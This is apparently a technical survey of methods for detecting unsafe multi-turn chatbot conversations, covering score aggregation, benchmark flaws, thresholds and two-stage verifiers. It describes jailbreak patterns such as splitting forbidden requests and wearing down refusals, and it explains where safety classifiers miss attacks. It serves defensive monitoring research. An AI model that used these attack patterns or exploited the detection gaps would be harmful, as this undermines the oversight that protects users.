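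The scenario description reduces this problem by telling the judge who the user is and what is at stake. That is enough for counting bad replies, but I don't think it is enough for judging the whole conversation. In the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, one model scored each turn separately and another read the complete conversation.

### Conversational Risk Accumulation

Mishra and colleagues use the term Conversational Risk Accumulation (CRA) for harm that builds up across acceptable turns. A conversation $S$ qualifies if it violates a policy, if every turn $t_i$ stays below a threshold under a score $g$ that reads only that turn, and if some score $G$ that also reads the history reaches its own threshold:

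$$y(S) = 1, \qquad \max_i g(t_i) < \tau, \qquad \max_i G(t_i \mid S_{1 \ldots i-1}) \ge \theta$$

Whether a conversation qualifies therefore depends on the classifier that supplies $g$. Conversation B qualifies at $\tau = 0.5$, although CUSUM can catch it from isolated scores, so the category is broader than the cases the limit rules out. As written, the third condition excludes almost nothing, because it requires only that a suitable $G$ exists, and a function that always returns 1 meets this requirement.

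The benchmark for testing detectors consists of 600 harmful and 600 harmless generated conversations on the same topics. All have eight user turns, so detectors can't use length to tell them apart. In each harmful conversation, the user splits a forbidden request into innocent-looking parts, wears down the chatbot's refusals, or collects facts about a person. A second version of the benchmark has the same structure but more varied wording, because GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the templates.

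The simplest proposed detector is a weighted sum of how far the topic has moved from the opening, how much sensitive information the chatbot has disclosed, and whether its refusals are becoming rarer. The conversation's score is the highest value this sum reaches. After each turn, CRA-Net, a neural network with about 52,000 parameters, uses the same three signals and five other features to estimate whether the conversation is unsafe. For comparison, two general guard models, Llama Guard 3-1B and Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, read the full transcript. The table gives AUROCs. The guards' results in the middle column come from a larger version of the dataset with two more attack patterns.

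| Detector | Original benchmark | Paraphrased | Human-transfer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fused score | 0.598 | 0.569 | 0.063 |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.829 | 0.919 |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | not reported | 0.996 | 0.695 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | not reported | 0.992 | 0.997 |

CRA-Net's fall from 0.993 to 0.829 suggests that it had partly learned the templates. It also performs poorly on some patterns left out of its training. When Mishra and colleagues left one pattern of the original benchmark out of training and tested on it, the AUROC was 1.00 for worn-down refusals, 0.447 for split requests and 0.000 for collected facts. In the last case, every harmless conversation received a higher risk score than every harmful one. The harmless conversations were about famous people such as Marie Curie, and the program that counts disclosures recognized more names in them than in the harmful conversations,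 which were about invented targets.

The study doesn't show that a turn classifier would miss these conversations, because its turn-level baseline takes the maximum of the topic-drift signal, not of a safety classifier's scores. One of the two patterns added later hides a single harmful request among long harmless ones, which suits taking the maximum per-turn score.

The human-transfer test uses 750 attacks from CoSafe, which the researchers describe as human-authored, and 222 ordinary chats from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared conversations. All have three user turns. CRA-Net, trained only on synthetic conversations, reached an AUROC of 0.919, well above Llama Guard but below Qwen3Guard. However, with the threshold chosen on the synthetic data, it caught only 20.7% of the attacks, at a false-positive rate of 1.8%. Qwen3Guard's reported false-positive rate at 90% recall is 100%, which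 is impossible given its AUROC above 0.95.

These AUROCs may also reflect differences between the two collections that have nothing to do with harm, as happened with the fused score. It had an AUROC of 0.9999 on the full CoSafe data, where turn count alone predicts the label perfectly. A single-turn conversation can't drift from its opening, so the score mostly separated short conversations from longer ones. When the researchers compared the three-turn attacks with 132 ShareGPT chats of the same length, the AUROC fell to 0.083. Ordinary users change the subject more than these attackers do, and changing the subject counts as a sign of danger in this score.

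The fused score's AUROC of 0.063 on the human-transfer test means that it separates the two groups well but ranks them in the wrong order. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.937, above CRA-Net's 0.919. But the reversed score would flag conversations for staying on topic, which is not what harm means. A detector can therefore reach 0.919 on this test without recognizing harm, so CRA-Net's result is weak evidence that it recognizes harm.

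Mishra and colleagues report that CRA-Net's false-positive rate on about 1,000 harmless ShareGPT chats was 11.6% with the threshold from the original benchmark and 20.0% with the threshold from the paraphrased version. Their results table gives the first rate as zero, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

A variant of CRA-Net, trained not to rely on which attack pattern is present, was meant to reduce such errors. On the version with five patterns, it flagged every harmless chat at a threshold of 0.476 and none at 0.492, so a tiny shift in scores on new traffic could bring all the false alarms back. Its reported recall also rises from 90% to 100% between those thresholds, which can't be right for a single model because raising the threshold can't add flags.

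### Pooling messages inside a classifier

The detector of Hu and colleagues turns each message separately into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its content. A second network compares these embeddings using attention, which gives some messages more weight than others, and it can also use individual words from the messages. The limit on isolated scores doesn't apply here, even though each embedding comes from one message, because an embedding can record whom a question was about and a single score can't.

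On the benchmark of 14,038 conversations described earlier, they removed parts of this second network and retrained it. All versions use a threshold of 0.5.

| Version | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| No access to individual words | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| No comparison between messages | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Mean of the embeddings | 75.6% | 4.6% |

With the mean, the detector misses about 1,431 of the 5,856 jailbreaks instead of 465, and raises 378 false alarms instead of 231. Hu and colleagues attribute the misses to dilution. But this version also can't compare messages, and the third row suggests that this matters a great deal.

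This experiment pools embeddings, not turn scores. The two are closer than they sound, because a linear classifier follows the mean, and for such a classifier the order of the steps makes no difference:

$$w \cdot \Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_t v_t\Bigr) + b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \,(w \cdot v_t + b)$$

Here $v_t$ is the embedding of message $t$, and $w$ and $b$ are the classifier's learned weights. The right-hand side is the average of one raw value per message. Because the classifier was trained on whole conversations, these values may not be good judgments of single messages. An operator who averages the scores of an already trained turn classifier could therefore get better or worse results.

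The experiment didn't test taking the maximum per-turn score, so we can't tell from it whether attention does better. Some attacks in the data split a task into harmless questions, which suits attention, while others insert one hostile message into an otherwise innocent conversation, which suits the maximum.

*Beyond Unsafe Detection* reports an ablation with a different outcome. Its detector also encodes turns separately before comparing them. When the researchers removed the comparison but kept a learned weighting of the turns, average precision (a summary of precision at all levels of recall) rose slightly, from 94.5% to 97.5%. The unsafe conversations in that benchmark therefore seem recognizable without comparing their turns. The test set has only 364 conversations and the researchers trained each version once, so the improvement may be noise. How much comparing turns helps evidently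 depends on how the attacks in a benchmark are constructed.

Hu and colleagues also compare their detector with prompted language models. The best of these, Claude Opus 4.7, had a recall of 78.3% and a false-positive rate of 5.8%. A version of Llama 3.3 70B given only the last four turns had a recall of 36.2%. Hu and colleagues trained their detector on 98,626 conversations that none of the prompted models had trained on. They removed duplicates, but the training and test data still share several sources and types of synthetic attack. Some of the detector's lead therefore probably comes from training on similar data, and the comparison can't show how much.

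### Finding the turns behind a score

A reviewer can tell which turn to check from the maximum of isolated scores but not from a whole-conversation score, and the maximum of contextual scores may lead them to the wrong turn. In the conversation about the woman's workplace, the contextual score might cross the threshold at the question about parking because of the three questions before it.

*Beyond Unsafe Detection* counts a user turn as evidence if the chatbot's replies become clearly safer when the researchers replace that turn with neutral text and have the chatbot answer the rest of the conversation again. Several turns can count as evidence even if none is harmful alone. The 117 test conversations with labelled evidence average about two such turns each (228 in total), out of nearly nine user turns. This may be an undercount, because for more than half of the data the researchers tested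 at most four turns per conversation.

The model gives the conversation a safety score and each user turn an evidence score. It caught 78.6% of unsafe conversations and flagged 5.5% of safe ones, with an AUROC of 0.940. On three outside collections of attacks, its recall was only 45.2%, 33.1% and 16.8%.

| Method | F1 for evidence turns | Top-ranked turn is evidence | Names evidence where none is labelled |
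|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 63.6% | 85.0% | 28.7% |
| Safety judge asked to name the turns | 39.5% | 83.0% | 94.7% |
| Chatbot asked about its own failure | 35.6% | 59.0% | 99.3% |

The safety judge, a general language model, finds the most important turn almost as often as the trained model. However, it nearly always flags something, even in conversations without labelled evidence. An operator could therefore use it to guide a reviewer through a conversation already known to be unsafe, but not to decide which conversations are unsafe.

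The labels are uncertain. Two annotators read the 182 test conversations labelled unsafe and agreed that 117 (64.3%) were at least partly unsafe. In 116 of those 117, the model highlighted words in at least one turn that the first annotator considered essential and at least one that the second did, though these were not always the same turn.

In a word-deletion experiment, removing the 15% of user words that the model ranked highest changed 48.4% of the unsafe test conversations from flagged to unflagged, compared with 11.2% when the same number of words was removed at random. Deleting words only from the last user message changed 2.2% of decisions, while deleting them only from earlier user messages changed 35.7%. A detector that scored only the final request would have missed most of what this model relied on.

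An operator with any whole-conversation classifier can avoid the need for labelled evidence by removing each user turn on its own and measuring how far the score falls. This takes one extra run of the classifier per turn. When this method was tested as a baseline, its selections included a turn that each annotator considered essential in 70.9% of conversations, compared with 99.1% for the trained model.

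Evidence scores are a poor way to flag conversations. On 587 harmless conversations written to look suspicious, the trained model wrongly marked 19.8% of user turns, and 42.2% of conversations had at least one marked turn. If the errors were independent, about 75% of average-length conversations would have had one, so the errors cluster. The same model's single score for the whole conversation wrongly flagged 20.4% of these conversations. The two thresholds aren't set for equal recall, but the gap is a reason to flag conversations by the conversation score and use the turn scores only to show the reviewer where to start reading.

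## Choosing a threshold and comparing rules fairly

For any aggregation rule, the operator has to decide how high the conversation score must be before the system acts. The right threshold depends on how harmful it is to act on a safe conversation compared with missing an unsafe one.

### A threshold from costs

Let $p$ be the probability that a conversation is unsafe, $C_{FN}$ the cost of missing an unsafe conversation and $C_{FP}$ the cost of flagging a safe one. Leaving the conversation alone costs $p\,C_{FN}$ on average, and flagging it costs $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

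$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If a miss is fifty times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a conversation is a 1/51, or about 2%, probability that it is unsafe. An operator who uses this threshold accepts up to fifty false alarms to catch one more unsafe conversation. The 2% applies to the least suspicious flagged conversation, so precision over all flags should be higher. In the earlier mental-health example, with 1% of conversations unsafe, overall precision was about 2%, so some of those flags would not be worth raising even under this weighting.

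The cost rule needs a calibrated probability that the whole conversation is unsafe. A threshold of 0.02 on the raw maximum would flag all four invented conversations, including C, where small talk scores 0.05 on every turn. The operator has to calibrate the conversation score itself, by grouping labelled conversations with similar scores and counting how many in each group are unsafe. Calibrating the turn scores isn't enough, because their maximum is then only a lower bound on the conversation's risk and their mean estimates the share of unsafe turns. Low thresholds need a lot of labelled data. If 2% of the conversations in a group are unsafe, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing no unsafe ones.

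Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose an operator calibrates scores on a test set where 25% of conversations are unsafe and then uses them on traffic where 1% are. If safe and unsafe conversations otherwise look the same in both, the odds that a given conversation is unsafe are 33 times lower in the traffic. The 2% threshold for the traffic then corresponds to a score of about 40% calibrated on the test set.

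An operator can also skip the probabilities and pick the threshold with the lowest cost on labelled conversations. If a share $\pi$ of conversations is unsafe, the average cost per conversation is

$$\pi\,C_{FN}\,(1-\text{recall}) + (1-\pi)\,C_{FP}\times\text{false-positive rate}$$

Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds for their Gemini probes in much this way. They gave the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts a weight of 50 and the miss rate a weight of 5. These weights apply to rates, not to single errors. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, each missed attack would count about a hundred times as much as each false alarm, even though the false-positive rate has ten times the weight of the miss rate.

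In an earlier version, the researchers gave misses a weight of only 1. Their preferred probe then flagged 1.6% of the harmless cybersecurity conversations instead of 11.5%, but missed 39% of the multi-turn attacks instead of 26%.

### Blocking, helping, reviewing and measuring

The costs depend on which response a flag triggers. The table uses invented numbers for three responses. The net benefit, which replaces $C_{FN}$ in the formula, is the harm a response averts in an unsafe conversation minus the response's own cost.

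| Response | Cost if safe | Net benefit if unsafe | Better than nothing above | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a helpline number | 0.1 | 10 | 1% | 1% to 2.2% |
| Send to a human reviewer | 1 | 50 | 2% | 2.2% to 39% |
| Block the conversation | 20 | 80 | 20% | above 39% |

Blocking is better than doing nothing once the risk passes 20%. But review does far less damage when the classifier is wrong, so if a reviewer is available, blocking is best only above 39%.

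The formula ignores the limit on how many conversations reviewers can read. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. A language model judged each conversation four times. For the first 10,000, clinicians read the 276 conversations that the judge had flagged at least once and Ash's own safety classifier had missed, and they found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 45. The clinicians could not sustain that much reading, so for the second 10,000 the researchers required three flags out of four. That left 68 conversations to read, of which 35 contained such material.

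Measuring how often a model fails calls for a different approach, because the share of flagged conversations is a biased estimate of the share that are unsafe. The detector of Hu and colleagues, with its recall of 92.1% and false-positive rate of 2.8%, would flag about 3.7% of conversations if 1% were unsafe. Researchers can correct for this:

$$\text{unsafe share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{recall} - \text{false-positive rate}}$$

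When harm is rare, a small error in the false-positive rate can change the corrected estimate a lot. If the false-positive rate in real traffic were 3.5% instead of 2.8%, the estimate would be 1.8% instead of 1%.

### A second check on flagged turns

A second check can often reduce false alarms with less loss of recall than a stricter threshold. A fast classifier scores every turn and flags any that reaches a low threshold, which is the maximum rule with a sensitive setting. A slower verifier, usually a larger language model that uses the context, then checks only the flagged turns. The conversation stays flagged if the verifier confirms at least one.

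Suppose the first stage catches 90% of unsafe turns and wrongly flags 3.1% of safe ones, and the verifier confirms 95% of the real cases and 20% of the false alarms. Recall per turn is then $0.90 \times 0.95$, or 85.5%, and the false-positive rate per turn is 0.62%. If errors are independent across turns, the share of safe 17-turn conversations that are flagged falls from 41% to 10%. Reaching 10% with a stricter threshold alone would cut recall per turn to about 74%. The verifier runs only about once for every two safe conversations. An operator has to measure the verifier's error rate on turns that the first stage flagged, because those are harder to judge than randomly sampled turns.

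In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind. The first stage is a small classifier modelled on MindGuard. A verifier, GPT-5-chat, then checks the flagged messages against a written policy and clears metaphors, academic discussion and past events that involve no current risk. Areias and colleagues measured the verifier's effect on two sets of single texts: Aegis 2.0, which contains prompts, and CRADLE Bench, which contains Reddit posts about mental health.

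| Dataset and system | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0, classifier alone | 90.7% | 88.8% | 10.0% |
| Aegis 2.0, with verifier | 98.2% | 87.7% | 1.6% |
| CRADLE Bench, classifier alone | 88.2% | 89.0% | 7.5% |
| CRADLE Bench, with verifier | 90.4% | 88.1% | 5.9% |

The verifier removed about 84% of the false alarms on Aegis 2.0 but only about a fifth on CRADLE Bench. On CRADLE Bench, the confidence intervals with and without the verifier overlap widely. Recall fell by about one percentage point on each dataset.

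On 662 simulated conversations, 499 of them labelled unsafe, the complete system caught 92% of the unsafe conversations and wrongly flagged 15% of the safe ones. These figures describe both stages together, so they don't show how much the verifier contributes in a conversation. With the same error rates, precision would be about 6% if only 1% of conversations were unsafe. Nine of the ten authors work for Sword Health, which supported the study.

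Areias and colleagues report a per-turn recall of only 57% and a per-turn false-positive rate of 4%. Conversation-level recall is much higher because one confirmed turn is enough to flag a conversation. If errors were independent, a 4% false-positive rate per turn would flag about 44% of safe conversations at the average length of 14 turns. The actual figure is 15%, so either the false alarms cluster in the same conversations, or many of them fall on safe turns in unsafe conversations.

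Ash also has a two-stage classifier. A model optimized for high recall flags user messages that might concern suicide or self-harm, and a slower language model verifies them. If it confirms a suicide risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources. Stamatis and colleagues found that the classifier had detected 456 of the 800 conversations that reached the audit's threshold. Clinicians confirmed that it had missed 80 real cases among the others. Even if all 456 detections were correct, the classifier caught at most 85% of the real cases in this group. The chatbot, which works independently of the classifier, had offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed cases.

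### What the first stage misses

A verifier can't recover harm that the first stage missed, because it only checks what the first stage flags. An operator who wants 95% recall therefore needs a first stage that catches at least 95% of harmful cases. One Ash user had worked out a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier didn't flag the messages, although the chatbot recognized the code and gave crisis resources. However, if the first stage misses a harmful turn but flags another turn in the same conversation, a verifier that reads the whole conversation may still find the harm.

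To learn how much the first stage misses, an operator has to read a random sample of conversations, including ones no classifier flagged. The sample has to be large when harm is rare. Clinicians read 600 random conversations for the Ash audit and found six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The audit's judge had flagged all six, but with so few cases its true recall could be as low as 54%.

Kramár and colleagues reduce the problem by using two thresholds. Their probe clears inputs that score at or below the lower threshold and flags those that score at or above the upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest. It therefore receives some inputs that the probe alone would narrowly have cleared, but the probe still clears any attack that scores below the lower threshold.

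This cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain. At its best setting, it passed about 8% of inputs to Flash according to the main text, or about 3% according to an appendix. The researchers chose this share using the test results, which slightly favours the cascade. Passing on more inputs increased the error, since the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong.

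### Asking the same model again

An operator can also check a verdict by asking for it repeatedly. In *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Karnam and Joshi (2026) tested this on 161 single texts from Aegis 2.0. A language model labels the same text as safe, unsafe or in need of escalation until one label is clearly ahead. If no label is clearly ahead after about a hundred calls, or if the winning label is escalation, the text goes to a second and then a third reviewer, each a language model with different instructions, and finally to a human.

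The false-positive rate fell from 15.9% with a single call (7 of 44 safe texts, 95% interval 7.9% to 29.4%) to 9.5% with this method (4 of 42, 95% interval 3.7% to 22.1%), while the miss rate stayed at 28.3%. This sample is too small to show that the improvement is real. Even if the method removed three false alarms and added none, a result that one-sided would occur by chance a quarter of the time. The second group is smaller because the rates exclude texts sent to human review, so some of the earlier false alarms may have gone to review instead of being cleared.

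Taking the majority of five calls at each stage left the rate at 15.9%. On 250 Reddit posts, the adaptive method reduced false positives only from 23.7% to 22.7%, and it needed about 80 calls per text. Repetition removes only the random part of a model's error. If a model misreads a metaphor nine times out of ten, asking it again usually produces the same mistake. The misses didn't change either, which Karnam and Joshi attribute to faulty labels, such as appropriate refusals marked as unsafe.

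### A fair comparison of rules

Anyone comparing aggregation rules should fix the conversation label first, because it can determine which rule scores best. An any-turn label favours the maximum, and a label for persistent patterns favours averages. The number of people reading each conversation can also affect the label. Areias and colleagues count a conversation as unsafe if at least one psychologist marked at least one turn. Five psychologists read the conversations for some patient profiles and three read the rest. If each reader had an independent 1% chance of wrongly marking a safe turn, a safe 14-turn conversation would be labelled unsafe 34% of the time with three readers and 51% with five. The psychologists agreed well about whole conversations, so the real effect is probably smaller.

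Each rule needs its own threshold, and its own $k$, window length or allowance if it uses one. Researchers should tune these on conversations outside the test set. Conversations from the same user or attack template should stay on the same side of the split, since a rule could otherwise do well by fitting quirks that recur in the test set.

The fairest single way to compare rules is by their recall at the same conversation-level false-positive rate. This rate should match the intended use, because the best rule at 10% may not be the best at 1%. Measuring a low rate precisely requires many safe conversations. For example, five false alarms among 500 safe conversations give a rate of 1%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.3% to 2.3%. Every comparison should include the maximum per-turn score, which a more complicated rule ought to beat, and a rule that uses only the number of turns.

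### What length can fake

A rule that uses only the number of turns can do surprisingly well. In the working paper *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) simulated 7,525 multi-turn attacks on four language models and tried to predict which ones would succeed. They turned each message into an embedding, treated each conversation as a path through these embeddings, and measured features such as the path's length and directness. Simple classifiers using these features reached an AUROC of 0.991.

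Almost all of this came from the number of turns, counting a user message and its reply as one turn. Attacks ended as soon as they succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while every failed attack ran to the limit of eight. Leaving out the turn count made no difference, because a path with more steps is also longer.

The researchers then took the 2,926 conversations with at least six turns and cut each to its first six. The AUROC fell to between 0.653 and 0.700. To estimate how much of the original result was due to length, they converted each AUROC into the distance between two normal distributions, measured in standard deviations:

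$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The distance is 3.35 for an AUROC of 0.991 and 0.74 for 0.700. If length and shape are independent, their squared distances add up, so length accounts for $1 - 0.74^2/3.35^2$, or about 95% of the total. This probably overstates the effect of length, because the shortened set leaves out every attack that succeeded within five turns, and the remaining cases may be harder to predict.

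Lengths like these would also distort a comparison of aggregation rules by lowering the maximum's AUROC, whereas the unequal lengths in CoSafe inflate it. If successful attacks have three turns and failed ones eight, a classifier that gives every turn a random score has an AUROC of 3/11, or 0.27, under the maximum and 0.50 under the mean.

Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results with and without equalizing conversation lengths, and using the gap to judge how much length affects the results. Cutting conversations short to equalize them can remove the harmful turn. Comparing unsafe conversations only with safe ones of the same length avoids this, but it requires both kinds at every length. A rule may legitimately use length if harmful conversations really are longer or shorter in the operator's traffic, but a difference caused by the test's turn limit shouldn't count in the rule's favor.

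Reporting results by length also shows whether a rule still works in long conversations. Areias and colleagues compared conversations of up to 10 turns, 11 to 18 turns, and 19 or more, and found no significant differences in performance. With only 163 safe conversations, the test could easily have missed a real difference. If each group had a third of them, and the false-positive rates in two groups were really 10% and 20%, the comparison would detect the difference only about 30% of the time.

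### Confidence intervals and the turn of the alarm

Turns from the same conversation aren't independent, so researchers should compute confidence intervals by resampling whole conversations. They draw as many conversations as the test set contains, with replacement, recalculate the results and repeat this thousands of times. If errors within 17-turn conversations have a correlation of 0.3, the interval for a per-turn rate should be about 2.4 times as wide as one that treats the turns as independent. When several conversations share an origin, researchers should resample the origins instead. For example, the 662 conversations in the study by Areias and colleagues come from 200 patient profiles, and some have identical openings.

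Each resample should include both rules' results on the same conversations, because the comparison depends on the interval for the difference between the rules. Suppose one rule catches 90 of 100 unsafe conversations and another catches 84. If the first rule catches everything the second does, they disagree on six conversations, all in the first rule's favour, and chance would produce a split that uneven only 3% of the time. If they instead disagree on 14, with ten favouring the first rule and four favouring the second, chance would produce a split at least that uneven 18% of the time.

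A comparison should also record when each alarm came, since a late one may prevent nothing. In the study by Areias and colleagues, the gap between the first turn that a psychologist marked and the system's first alarm averaged 1.90 turns, but the median was zero, so a minority of long delays raised the average. When the psychologists disagreed about where the risk began, they differed by 1.97 turns on average.

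For a system meant to prevent harm, the most useful measure is the share of unsafe conversations it flags by the first unsafe turn. Unlike average delay, this measure also counts missed conversations against a rule. The rules being compared must again have equal false-positive rates, because a rule that flags every conversation at turn 1 would score 100%.
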